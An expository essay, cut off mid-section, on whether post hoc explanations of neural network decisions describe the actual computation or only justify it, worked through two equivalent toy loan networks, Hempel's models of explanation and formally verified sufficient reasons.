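# Post hoc explanations of neural network decisions: whether they reveal the inference or justify it

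## How a neural network reaches a decision and what "why?" can ask

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by arithmetic on numbers learned from examples. Neural networks and simpler automated systems now help decide who gets credit, which patients are treated first and which streets the police patrol (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, 2026). People affected by a decision usually want to know the reasons for it, but the network's arithmetic doesn't include reasons in words. Those come from a second program that studies the network or, if the network is a language model, from text the model writes about itself. An explanation is post hoc if it is produced after the decision and by something other than the process that made the decision. The field that builds these explanations is called explainable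 AI, a name that spread after DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, called for proposals in 2016. People have disagreed ever since about whether the explanations reveal how a network reached its output or only make the output look reasonable.

### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies each of its numerical inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. This is the standard description, given in the lecture slides *Natural Language Processing* (Zettlemoyer, 2026). The size of a weight determines how strongly an input affects the sum, and its sign determines the direction of the effect. One common choice of non-linear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative values into zero and leaves other values unchanged, so ReLU(0.5) is 0.5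 and ReLU(−0.5) is 0. Without a non-linear function, any number of connected units could be replaced by a single weighted sum.

Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Once the weights are set, the network turns an input into an output through a fixed calculation called the forward pass. Engineers call running a trained network on a new input "inference", without implying that the computation resembles human reasoning.

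Training, not a programmer, sets the network's weights. *Large Language Models* (Wollowski, 2024) describes training as a loop that runs the forward pass on a batch of examples, averages the errors, and adjusts the weights based on those averages. The loop repeats until the outputs fit the examples.

### Two loan networks with the same outputs

Suppose a lender gives every applicant an income score *a* and a savings score *b*, each from 0 to 1, and approves a loan when a network's output is 0.6 or more. The lender could use either of two small networks. Both have one hidden layer of two units, zero biases and an output that adds the two units' values.

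Network A computes ReLU(*b*) + ReLU(*a* − *b*).

Network B computes ReLU(*a*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*).

In network A, one unit has a weight of 1 on savings and 0 on income, so it outputs the savings score unchanged. The other has a weight of 1 on income and −1 on savings, so it outputs the amount by which income exceeds savings, or zero otherwise. Network B has the same design with the two scores swapped.

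| Applicant | Steps in network A | Steps in network B | Output of both | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.5 | 0.8 + 0 | 0.8 | approve |
| *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.8 | 0.8 + 0 | 0.3 + 0.5 | 0.8 | approve |
| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.1 | 0.5 + 0 | 0.5 | refuse |

The two networks agree for every applicant, not just these three. If *a* is at least *b*, network A adds the gap *a* − *b* to *b* and gets *a*. If *a* is smaller, the gap term is zero and the output is *b*. Network A therefore outputs the larger score, max(*a*, *b*), and so does network B, by the same argument with *a* and *b* swapped. Both networks use the identity max(*s*, *t*) = *t* + ReLU(*s* − *t*), which Myrisiotis (2026) uses as a starting point for larger networks in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*. (Applying a separate ReLU to *t* changes nothing, because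 the scores are never negative.) The lender therefore approves anyone with at least one score of 0.6 or more.

*The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022) gives another way to compute the same number, (ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*) + *a* + *b*)/2. For the applicant with 0.8 and 0.3, this is (0.5 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.8. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls networks "functionally equivalent" if their outputs match on every input, even if they work differently inside. The paper points out that when a network has more adjustable weights than its task requires, two different settings of the weights may give the same function.

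Training does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose network A's output layer multiplies the gap unit by 0.8 instead of 1. For the applicant with scores of 0.8 and 0.3, it outputs 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the target is 0.8, this output is too low, and a training step might raise the weight to 0.85, which brings the output to 0.725. Further steps remove the remaining error. But a network that started out nearer to B could also be trained until it had no error. Both networks would then be correct on any set of examples whose target is the larger score, so such examples give no reason to favour one over the other.

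The two networks still work differently inside. If the first applicant's savings score rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the units of network A change from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.4, while those of network B stay at 0.8 and 0. An observer who sees only the scores and decisions could test every possible applicant without finding out which network the lender runs.

### Three things a person may want to know

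Someone who asks "Why was the loan approved?" may be asking any of three questions, which have largely unrelated answers: what produced the output of 0.8, what makes that output likely to be correct, or what makes it right for the lender to act on it.

Explaining what produced an output means describing the computation. In network A, the savings score contributed 0.3 and the income score's lead over it contributed 0.5, while in network B the income score contributed everything. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey of methods for interpreting machine learning, proposes a rough test by which a why-question is answered when the person can no longer keep asking why. If someone keeps asking why about network A, the first answer is that the output was 0.8 because one unit gave 0.3 and the other gave 0.5. The second unit gave 0.5 because the income score exceeded the savings score by that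 much and the weights were 1 and −1. The weights had those values because of training, which is part of the network's history and not of the forward pass.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which applies findings from the social sciences to the subject, distinguishes two kinds of "why" question, "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, not for a purpose, whereas people make ball bearings round for a purpose. Asking what produced the 0.8 is a "how come?" question. The lender may well have had a purpose in installing the network, but the subtraction in network A is there because training put it there, and asking what the network meant by it doesn't help explain it.

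Whether the output is likely to be correct is a separate question. A high score amounts to a prediction that the applicant will repay, and a person may ask for grounds to believe it. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher of science Carl Hempel distinguished two kinds of why-question. Some take a fact for granted and ask how it came about, as when someone asks why the moon looks larger near the horizon. Others respond to a claim, such as "He must have died of a heart attack", and ask for evidence that it is true. Hempel called the fact to be explained the explanandum. He also linked the two kinds of question by arguing that an adequate explanation of why something is so must also supply potential grounds for believing that it is so.

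When a neural network assesses an applicant, it is easy to confuse two claims: that the network output 0.8, and that the applicant will repay. The arithmetic of network A fully justifies believing the first claim, but by itself it gives no reason to believe the second, which depends on such things as how past applicants with similar incomes behaved. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) retells a medical case that shows the difference. Neural networks had beaten older methods by a wide margin at predicting which pneumonia patients would fare worst. In the training records, however, patients with a history of asthma died less often than others, because hospitals knew they were at higher risk and treated them sooner. If a network lowers its risk estimate because a patient has asthma, then citing the asthma correctly explains the estimate but also gives a strong reason to distrust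 it.

Some explanation methods openly address whether a prediction is correct. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown used knowledge of the subject area to generate plain-language justifications for users with no training in machine learning. In their experiment, the justifications significantly helped people decide whether a prediction was accurate. Justifications can provide this help without describing the network's steps.

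A further question is whether the lender should act on the output. Tajouri and colleagues reserve "explanation" for an account of what actually happened in the decision process, and "justification" for reasons meant to show that the decision is acceptable. Their example justification for refusing a loan cites the institution's credit policy and the aim of not exposing applicants to financial risk they cannot bear. The weights of networks A and B contain no such reasons. Knowing the full computation can even weaken the case for acting on it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple, fully transparent rule for allocating donor organs that weighs all the proper factors and then lowers the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car. People should reject the rule's results because they can see exactly what produced them.

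It is partly an open question which of these things people want when they demand an explanation. Many lawyers read European data protection law as giving people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, suggest that the purpose of this right is arguably justification, because those affected want to know the reasons that support the decision. They add that giving those reasons still requires some explanation of how the decision came about, though not a complete one.

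### Why the weights of a large network do not answer

For networks A and B, anyone can work out by hand, from the weights, what produced the output. This does not work for large networks. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, grants that some systems are opaque because their owners keep them as trade secrets, and others because most people lack the technical background. But a network can also be opaque to the engineers who built it. They may know how every unit works, how the units connect and how training set the weights, and still be unable to tell why the system does what it does.

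Neural networks are hard to understand partly because of their size. Fleisher mentions networks with hundreds of billions of connections; at one weight per second, reading a hundred billion of them would take more than three thousand years. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes the internal state of such systems as millions of interdependent values, which may be too complex for people to comprehend. Beisbart and Räz apply a related notion of opacity from the philosophy of computer simulation, on which a computation is opaque if it has too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time.

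A network can be hard to understand even when it is small enough to read in full, so size is probably not the deeper problem. Myrisiotis constructs a network that outputs the largest of six numbers, with hidden layers of 17 and 41 units. It has at most 840 weights, all multiples of one sixth. A person could read them in a quarter of an hour but would learn very little about what the network does. A computer search found the arrangement, and proving that it always yields the maximum involves dozens of terms that cancel one another. A readable network for the same task compares the numbers in pairs and then compares the winners, but it needs one more hidden layer. Network A is easy to read because each of its intermediate results has a meaning that a person can name, such as "the amount by which income exceeds savings". Training does not favour such results. Beisbart and Räz note that researchers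 cannot easily match the activity of units in large networks to features that people recognise in the data.

Beisbart and Räz discuss a view from Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher that a neural network is a causal system like any other, so its outputs already have causal explanations, even if these are unwieldy and hard to take in. Beisbart and Räz are not persuaded, because researchers who work on the problem do not seem to have an explanation that they only need to simplify. The disagreement changes little for the person who asked about a loan, since a printout of every weight and intermediate value would fully record what produced the output, but the applicant would learn nothing from it.

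Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and GPT, are networks of this large kind. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Course notes from Calvin University describe each step as predicting the next token from everything before it. A forward pass over the text so far gives a probability for every possible next token, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and another forward pass begins. A reply of two hundred tokens therefore takes about two hundred forward passes. If a lender has a language model assess an application and then asks why it recommended approval, the model generates its answer in the same way, through further forward passes that come after the ones that produced the recommendation.

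### How one answer can pass for another

Suppose the lender runs network B and writes to the applicant with scores of 0.8 and 0.3: "We approved your loan because you have a good income and some savings to fall back on." The savings contributed nothing to the 0.8 in network B, although they do make repayment more likely and a responsible lender should care about them. The applicant will read "because" as a report of what happened, and the letter would fit network A better.

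The main worry about post hoc explanations is that they may appear to describe what produced an output while instead giving reasons to think it correct, or right to act on. Babic and colleagues criticize the most widely used methods on roughly these grounds. In their view, these methods are presented as giving the reasons that produced a decision, but give at most reasons that would justify it. Camburu raises the same concern about networks that explain their decisions in sentences, since a well-argued explanation can reassure readers without reflecting how the network decided.

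An explanation can include a justification without any intent to deceive. In a paper devoted to keeping the two apart, Tajouri and colleagues write a sample explanation for a refused loan, which says that the applicant's income is below the threshold "required to safely cover monthly loan installments". Comparing income with a threshold may well be a step in the decision, but the claim that the threshold is safe is an argument in its favour.

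## Induction and deduction in a network's decision

A letter explaining a refused loan usually has three parts, even if it leaves one of them unsaid: a rule (the lender refuses people whose income is too low), a case (this applicant's income is too low) and a conclusion (so the lender refused). A neural network, by contrast, gets its weights from the statistics of past loans. The mismatch suggests a quick argument against almost every post hoc explanation:

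1. A neural network reasons inductively, from statistical patterns in examples.
2. The explanations that people receive are deductive: they state a rule and a case, and the conclusion follows.
3. So the explanation cannot be the reasoning that produced the decision.

(An argument is deductive if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are true. It is inductive if the premises only make the conclusion more or less probable.)

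The argument has some historical support, but it fails as it stands because "reasons inductively" conflates things that happen at different times. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes MYCIN, an early program that helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs by applying a set of inference rules. If MYCIN gave a rule as its reason, it had applied that rule. A trained network has no such set of rules, so a rule in an explanation of its output must come from somewhere else.

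### Where the induction is

Training is inductive, because fitting a finite set of examples does not guarantee correct outputs for any other input. A network that fits ten thousand past loans, for example, may still misjudge the next applicant. Engineers therefore also test the network on examples they held back, as Räz (2024) notes in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*.

The forward pass is a calculation, so its result follows deductively from the weights and the inputs. Given network A's weights and the scores 0.8 and 0.3, the output has to be 0.8. In a language model, the forward pass gives a probability for each possible next token, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. When it does, the chosen token follows deductively only if the premises also include the random number used to pick it.

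The claim that this applicant will repay is inductive again, since it rests on how similar applicants behaved in the past.

So induction is involved in how the network got its weights and in how well its output supports a forecast, but not in the step from 0.8 and 0.3 to an approval. People are asking about that step when they ask how the decision was made.

Even if the forward pass were inductive, a deductive explanation of it could still be accurate, as long as the premises were true of the forward pass. Astronomers, for example, deduce the position of Mars from Newton's laws, although the planet's motion is not a deduction.

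The explanation "refused because income was low" goes wrong for the applicant with an income score of 0.5 and a savings score of 0.4, whom both networks refuse. For the refusal to follow from the low income, the lender's system would have to refuse everyone with an income score of 0.5 or lower, but the applicant with 0.3 for income and 0.8 for savings got a loan. The letter's explanation therefore relies on a rule that doesn't fit either network's decisions. Both networks' decisions do fit the rule "refuse if both scores are below 0.6", but neither network compares each score with 0.6 separately, and the only comparison with 0.6 comes at the end, after the addition.

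### Hempel's two models

Philosophers of science have worked on deductive explanation since 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" roughly means "involving laws"). An explanation on this model has the following form:

- L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws)
- C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular facts)
- Therefore E (the explanandum)

E must follow from the premises, the premises must be true, and the deduction must need at least one of the laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives Hempel's example of a law, "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure," which can help explain why a particular gas expanded. "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" may also be true, but it doesn't explain why any member is bald. Nobody has found a generally accepted definition that separates the two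 kinds of statement. An explanation in this model is meant to show that someone who had known the laws and the facts would have expected E.

Many laws are only statistical, and for these Hempel added the inductive-statistical model:

- p(G | F) = r (a share r of all cases of F are cases of G)
- This is a case of F
- So, with strength r, this is a case of G

The explanation is good only if r, the probability that the law and the facts give to the outcome, is high. If most people with a streptococcus infection recover after taking penicillin, and Jones had the infection and took penicillin, then that law and those facts about Jones explain why Jones recovered.

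Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers with an income score above 0.7, of whom 900 repaid. The applicant with scores of 0.8 and 0.3 belongs to this group, so the lender can expect repayment with a strength of 0.9. But suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 had savings scores below 0.35, and that only 20 of these repaid, compared with 880 of the other 900. The applicant belongs to this smaller group too, and now the lender should expect a default with a strength of 0.8. The premises of both inferences are true, but their conclusions are opposed. Deductions can't conflict in this way, because true premises never entail contradictory conclusions.

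Hempel called this the ambiguity of inductive-statistical explanation. He required an explanation to use the narrowest relevant group that the explainer knows about, which here is the group with low savings. The conclusion then depends on what the lender knows. If the lender finds out that 15 of those 100 borrowers had a guarantor, that all 15 repaid, and that this applicant has one too, the conclusion changes back.

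Statistical explanations of separate events also can't always be combined into an explanation of all the events together, as deductive ones can. Hempel called this nonconjunctiveness. If ten applicants each have an independent 0.9 chance of repaying and all of them repay, the statistics explain each repayment. They don't explain why all ten repaid, because the chance of that was only about 0.35.

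An explainer can easily pick a reference group that the network doesn't use. Networks A and B both output 0.8 for an applicant with scores of 0.8 and 0.3 and for one with scores of 0.8 and 0.8. A letter that cites the repayment record of people with high incomes and low savings therefore relies on a distinction that doesn't affect the output.

### Deducing a fact without explaining it

An argument can meet all of Hempel's conditions and still explain nothing. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. The height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the laws of light explain the length of the shadow. One can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the angle and the same laws, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres tall.

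The same thing happens with the loan networks. We can deduce that the income score is 0.8 from network A's weights, the savings score of 0.3 and the output of 0.8. The deduction is sound, but nobody would say that the applicant has a good income because the network's output was 0.8.

Another problem is that a valid deduction can include a premise that is irrelevant to why its conclusion is true. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, no man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, and so John Jones doesn't get pregnant. Another philosopher, Henry Kyburg, imagined a witch who puts a hex on table salt. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so one can deduce that this sample will dissolve, but it would dissolve without the hex too.

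A lender could accidentally send a letter like this: "Our system approves everyone with an income score above 0.6 and a savings score below 0.5, and yours are 0.8 and 0.3." The rule is true of both networks, and the approval follows from it. The savings condition is as irrelevant as the hex, but the applicant will conclude that low savings helped.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual diagnosis is that the failed explanations don't cite causes. Hempel and his followers couldn't simply accept this, because they wanted to define causes in terms of laws rather than the reverse. Salmon at first tried to use statistics alone. On his statistical relevance model, an explanation divides a population into groups with different rates of the outcome, until no further division of a group changes its rate. It then gives the rate in each group and says which group the case belongs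 to. Pills are left out of the explanation for men, because they make no difference to a man's chance of pregnancy. In the lender's records, leaving guarantors aside, the explanation would give a repayment rate of 0.9 for all 1,000 borrowers, 0.2 for those with low savings and about 0.98 for the rest, and place the applicant in the low-savings group. Salmon didn't require a high probability, so these figures would explain the applicant's repayment just as well as a default.

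Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, connects this model to neural networks. He proves that Salmon's groupings are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics, summaries of the data that keep everything relevant to the outcome and nothing else. According to information bottleneck theory, deep networks approach such summaries during training by first storing more and more information about the inputs, then discarding what they don't need for the prediction.

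Suppose an applicant's chance of repaying depended only on the larger of the two scores. The larger score would then be the minimal sufficient statistic, and it is what networks A and B output. That would be a good explanation of why the networks predict well, but it is the same for both and leaves out how either one computes the larger score.

### Whether the weights explain the output

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that networks are already explainable by Hempel's standard and several others. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained it on 41,479 images, and in clinical use it agreed with experts on 90% of cases. Erasmus and colleagues would explain a classification of "dense" by deducing it from every weight, the connections between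 the units, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category.

Network A's weights and zero biases, the ReLU rule, the final addition and the scores 0.8 and 0.3 are enough to deduce that its output is ReLU(0.3) + ReLU(0.5) = 0.8.

A real network has a much longer list, but Erasmus and colleagues hold that length is irrelevant. Their indefeasibility thesis is that adding complexity to an explanation never makes the phenomenon less explainable. If E follows from a law, it also follows from a hundred laws that together entail that law. They extend the argument to statistical explanations and to explanations that cite causes or mechanisms, because a complicated mechanism is still a mechanism. Complexity can, however, destroy understanding, which also depends on the person who receives the explanation.

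Erasmus and colleagues accept that the story about the hexed salt is still a deductive-nomological explanation, though a much worse one. This weakens their thesis, because "explainable" then means so little that an applicant could receive an explanation and be misled by it. Their reply to the argument from induction still succeeds, however, because there is a deductive account of the network's output in which every line describes the network correctly.

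Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, considers the thesis either trivial or false, depending on what "explanation" means. If it means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, then there is always an explanation. If it means a true account that somebody can give, he thinks there often isn't one for deep networks.

One of Páez's reasons is that weights are not laws. Hempel required laws to be general and excluded any statement that amounts to a finite list of particular facts. A description of a trained network is such a list. Páez is right about the weights, but a defender of the thesis could put them among the particular facts, next to the applicant's scores, and use "every unit outputs ReLU of its weighted sum plus its bias" as the general premise. The conclusion would still follow deductively. However, engineers would have stipulated the general premise, and it would not be a law of nature,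 so this fits Hempel's model only loosely.

Páez's other main objection is that nobody can verify which of many equivalent sets of weights produced a given output, so nobody can give a true account of that output. He relies on a textbook definition by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, who call a model identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks often fail this test, as networks A and B illustrate.

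This doesn't follow, because identifiability is about what the training data can determine, and the lender doesn't have to work out the weights from the data. The weights are in a file, and the computer uses them in every forward pass. An engineer can open the file, find the weights 1 and −1 in the expected places, and know that the lender runs network A. The engineer can also record the value of every hidden unit during the calculation. The objection does hold for people without access, such as an applicant who sees only scores and decisions. But they lack access because the lender keeps the file private, and the lender could choose to share it.

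Páez has a stronger case against the statistical half of the proposal. Erasmus and colleagues use the inductive-statistical model to explain a network's accuracy by the details of its training. Páez points out that this changes what is being explained, because Hempel's model was meant to explain individual events. Knowing that a cat detector is almost always right gives us a reason to trust its output for a particular picture, but doesn't explain how it produced that output.

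Whether complexity matters also depends on the theory of explanation. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts that the thesis holds on the four theories that Erasmus and colleagues discuss, but adds a fifth on which it fails. According to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, science explains by deriving a wide range of facts from a few patterns of argument, which must be strict enough that their instances resemble one another in more than a trivial way. Newton's laws cover planets, tides and projectiles, whereas the mammogram network covers images of breast tissue and needs a separate premise for every weight. On Kitcher's view, more premises make an explanation worse as an explanation, so Prasetya concludes that such networks are not explainable in this sense.

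He allows for an exception if someone finds a small set of principles from which all the weights follow. For the loan networks, the short principle that each output is the larger of the two scores covers at least the outputs. It unifies every possible applicant under one premise, for both network A and network B. A unifying explanation may therefore have to leave out the steps that distinguish one network from another.

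Räz notes that no universally accepted theory of scientific explanation has emerged in the decades since Hempel. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) name several philosophers who think explainable AI misuses the word "explanation" and several who are more optimistic.

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, suspects that most of these theories are a poor fit because they deal with physical events, whereas a trained network is a mathematical object. Many different machines can run the same network, and strictly speaking there are causes only in the machines. He therefore compares explanations of networks with explanations in mathematics, and looks for ways the output depends on the input, the weights or the training data, that is, what the output would have been if one of these had been different. For instance, if the first applicant's income score had been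 0.7, either network would have output 0.7.

The flagpole then becomes a problem again, because mathematical relations can be read in both directions. Some philosophers reply that the backward direction is indeterminate, since many different inputs would give the same changed output. Buijsman doesn't think this is enough, because software can already compute the nearest input with a desired output, and with a suitable measure of distance there is only one. His own answer is that programs run in a fixed order. Any machine that runs the network has the input before it computes the output, so the output depends on the input and never the reverse. The 0.8 therefore can't explain the applicant's income. But Buijsman's argument for this asymmetry relies on causation in the machines, not on the mathematics alone.

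Buijsman also describes explanations that don't need the network's weights. A theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues shows that, apart from special cases, no system can satisfy three common statistical definitions of fairness at once if two groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs. If a lender's network meets two of the definitions and fails the third, the theorem explains why it couldn't have met all three. This explanation is deductive and fully correct, and it would be the same for any other network.

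### Sufficient reasons

Computer scientists have developed deductive explanations that come with a proof. A sufficient reason for the decision of a network *f* on an input *x* is a minimal set *S* of input features whose values guarantee that decision. This means that *f* makes the same decision for every allowed input that agrees with *x* on the features in *S*, and that dropping any feature from *S* would lose this guarantee. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) notes that the literature also calls a sufficient reason an "abductive explanation" or a "prime implicant explanation".

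For the applicant with scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the income score alone is a sufficient reason. Whatever the savings score is, the larger of the two is at least 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.6. The resulting explanation has exactly the form criticized in the argument from induction: everyone with an income score of 0.8 gets a loan, this applicant has an income score of 0.8, so this applicant gets a loan. But unlike the rule in the letter about low income, this rule is provably true of the network. And because the set has to be minimal, it cannot contain idle conditions like the one about savings below 0.5.

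Unlike an approval, the refusal of the applicant with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 has no single score as a sufficient reason, because a high value of the other score would have led to approval. Only the two scores together are sufficient. A lender that checked its letters this way would have to stop giving low income alone as the reason for such a refusal.

A decision can also have several sufficient reasons. For an applicant with scores of 0.8 and 0.7, the income score and the savings score are each sufficient alone. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) aptly describes these as multiple ways to "justify" a prediction. Sufficient reasons can also differ in length. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) give an example with three features in which the second and third are sufficient together, and neither can be dropped, while the first is sufficient alone.

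*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard algorithm for finding a sufficient reason. The algorithm starts with all the input values and tries to release them one at a time. If the guarantee still holds without a value, the algorithm drops that value permanently; otherwise it keeps it. The result can depend on the order in which it tries them. For the applicant with 0.8 and 0.7, it returns savings as the reason if it tries to release income first, and income if it tries savings first. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which features are important, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

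Each attempt requires a proof about every value the free inputs might take. One method is to send ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Bassan and colleagues show this on a small network that, for the input (0, 1, 1), gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. They hold the last two inputs at 1 and let the first vary from 0 to 1. The score for class 1 then lies between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55, so class 2 always scores higher.

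Ranges can be too coarse, however. With the income score fixed at 0.8 and savings varying from 0 to 1, network B's income unit gives exactly 0.8 and its other unit gives between 0 and 0.2, so the output is at least 0.8 and the proof succeeds. In network A, the savings unit ranges from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 0.8, so the method can establish only that the output lies between 0 and 1.8. It treats the two ranges as independent, although one unit falls as the other rises. The guarantee still holds for network A, but this method can't prove it. A finer method would use the fact that ReLU(0.8 − *b*) is never less than 0.8 − *b*, so the sum is at least 0.8. Boumazouza and colleagues use linear bounds of this kind. Their method can also fail to prove a guarantee that holds, and the explanation then keeps unnecessary input values.

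Exact proofs take a lot of computation. Checking whether a set is sufficient is a standard network verification problem. It is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. The algorithm described by Bassan and colleagues runs one such check for each input feature, and the minimal set it finds is not necessarily the smallest. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard even for decision trees. For neural networks, it belongs to a class of problems that experts expect to remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP-complete problem in a single step, according to results collected in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026). *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that the problem is just as hard when the set may be larger than the smallest by a factor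 of almost the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 28 for an image of 784 pixels.

Researchers have therefore computed sufficient reasons only for small networks. Boumazouza and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 784 input pixels and two hidden layers of ten units, about 8,000 weights in total. The leading earlier method, VERIX+, took 14 seconds on average and returned 280 pixels. Combined with their own method, it took about as long and returned 224. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, VERIX+ took 185 seconds per explanation. The new method found a smaller set in 7 seconds, but without a guarantee that it was minimal. Guaranteeing a minimal set raised the time to 138 seconds. The largest network they tried was a compact image classifier whose biggest layer has about 100,000 weights, and they believe they were the first to produce formal explanations for a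 network of this type. Fleisher mentions networks with hundreds of billions of connections, which are more than a million times larger.

An explanation made of 224 pixels, more than a quarter of the image, also isn't a rule that anyone would recognise as a reason for reading a digit as a 7. But the guarantee that the set is sufficient is useful, because Bassan and colleagues found that most of the sets produced by heuristic methods, which search without proof, were not sufficient.

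The researchers had to weaken the guarantee to get even these results. In these experiments, a free pixel may vary only within 0.05 of its original value for digits, or 0.01 for traffic signs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanation therefore covers small disturbances of one image and does not apply to other images. The same restriction can leave the explanation of a loan decision empty. If each score may move by at most 0.05, the applicant with scores of 0.8 and 0.3 gets a loan in every case, so no score has to stay fixed and the sufficient reason is the empty set. Boumazouza and colleagues treat this as a case with no valid explanation.

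Sufficient reasons won't reveal a network's steps, even if faster computers and better bounds push these limits back. Whether a set of values guarantees a decision depends only on which inputs lead to which decisions, so networks A and B have the same sufficient reasons for every applicant. The proof that an income score of 0.8 is enough uses only the fact that both networks output the larger score. But the income score supplied the entire output of 0.8 in network B, while 0.3 of it came from the savings unit in network A. If the lender runs network A and writes "your income was enough, whatever your savings", the statement is true, but the applicant will probably conclude, wrongly, that the system never used the savings score.

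## What it means for an explanation to come after the decision

Calling an explanation post hoc can mean that it came after the decision, that a different procedure produced the explanation, or that it had no influence on the decision. All three are true of a letter that a second program writes the day after a network refuses a loan. In other cases, only one or two are true. We can't tell much about an explanation's accuracy from the fact that it came late or had no influence on the decision.

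### Late, separate and idle

An explanation is late if it is produced only after the decision is settled. It is separate if it comes from a different procedure than the one that made the decision. It is causally idle if changing it alone would not have changed the decision. A late explanation is always idle, because changing it cannot alter a decision already made. An explanation produced before the decision can also be idle, and one produced by a separate procedure can still affect the decision.

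Suppose the lender's computer saves the value of each hidden unit while network A runs, so that the file for the applicant with scores of 0.8 and 0.3 contains 0.3 and 0.5. A clerk who opens the file a month later is reading a record made during the computation. The file had no effect on the output, which would still have been 0.8 if the 0.5 in the file had been replaced with 0.1. The file is accurate because it would have contained a different number if the unit's value had been different. A thermometer is useful for the same reason, since its reading depends on the room's temperature even though changing the reading would not warm the room.

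A surrogate model, a simpler model fitted afterwards to the network's outputs, is late, separate and idle. It depends on the network only through those outputs. Networks A and B have the same outputs, so the same fitting procedure with the same applicants produces the same surrogate for both.

Now suppose the lender scraps both networks and has a computer apply three rules in order: approve if the income score is at least 0.6; otherwise approve if the savings score is at least 0.6; otherwise refuse. The decisions stay the same. For the applicant with 0.8 and 0.3, "approved because your income score is at least 0.6" now states the rule that decided the loan. Without that rule, the computer would have gone on to the savings score of 0.3 and refused. But if the lender kept network A and only printed the rules for its customers, the same sentence would be separate from the network's computation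 and have no effect on the decision. So you can't tell from an explanation's wording whether it is post hoc.

Language models complicate the order in time, because an answer can be settled before it appears. A lender may ask a model to write its reasons first and its recommendation last. If the recommendation was already fixed when the writing began, the reasons come first on the page but are idle. (Researchers test for this by editing the reasons and checking whether the answer changes.)

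An explanation produced separately from a decision can still affect the outcome. For example, a second program might draft reasons for each loan refusal, which a loan officer reads before signing. If the draft is bad enough, the officer may approve the loan instead.

| Explanation | Late? | Separate? | Idle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log that the computation writes and a person reads later | Only the reading is | No | Yes |
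| Surrogate fitted afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rule list whose steps are the decision | No | No | No |
| Reasons written before an answer that was already fixed | Later than the decision, earlier than the printed answer | Same network, different forward passes | Yes |
| Draft reasons that an officer reads before signing | Later than the network's output, earlier than the officer's decision | Yes | No |

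### Replaying the rules

The contrast between replaying a decision and composing an account of it goes back to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, explanation began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by the program's builders, reports that Edward Shortliffe added a command to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that physicians could use the display too if it were in English. Randall Davis later turned the command into two, WHY and HOW.

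*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands worked. During a consultation, MYCIN built a record called the history tree. Each node represented a goal, such as identifying an organism, and stored the question or rules MYCIN had used to pursue it. The node also stored whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. WHY moved up the tree towards the main goal, and HOW moved down towards the evidence.

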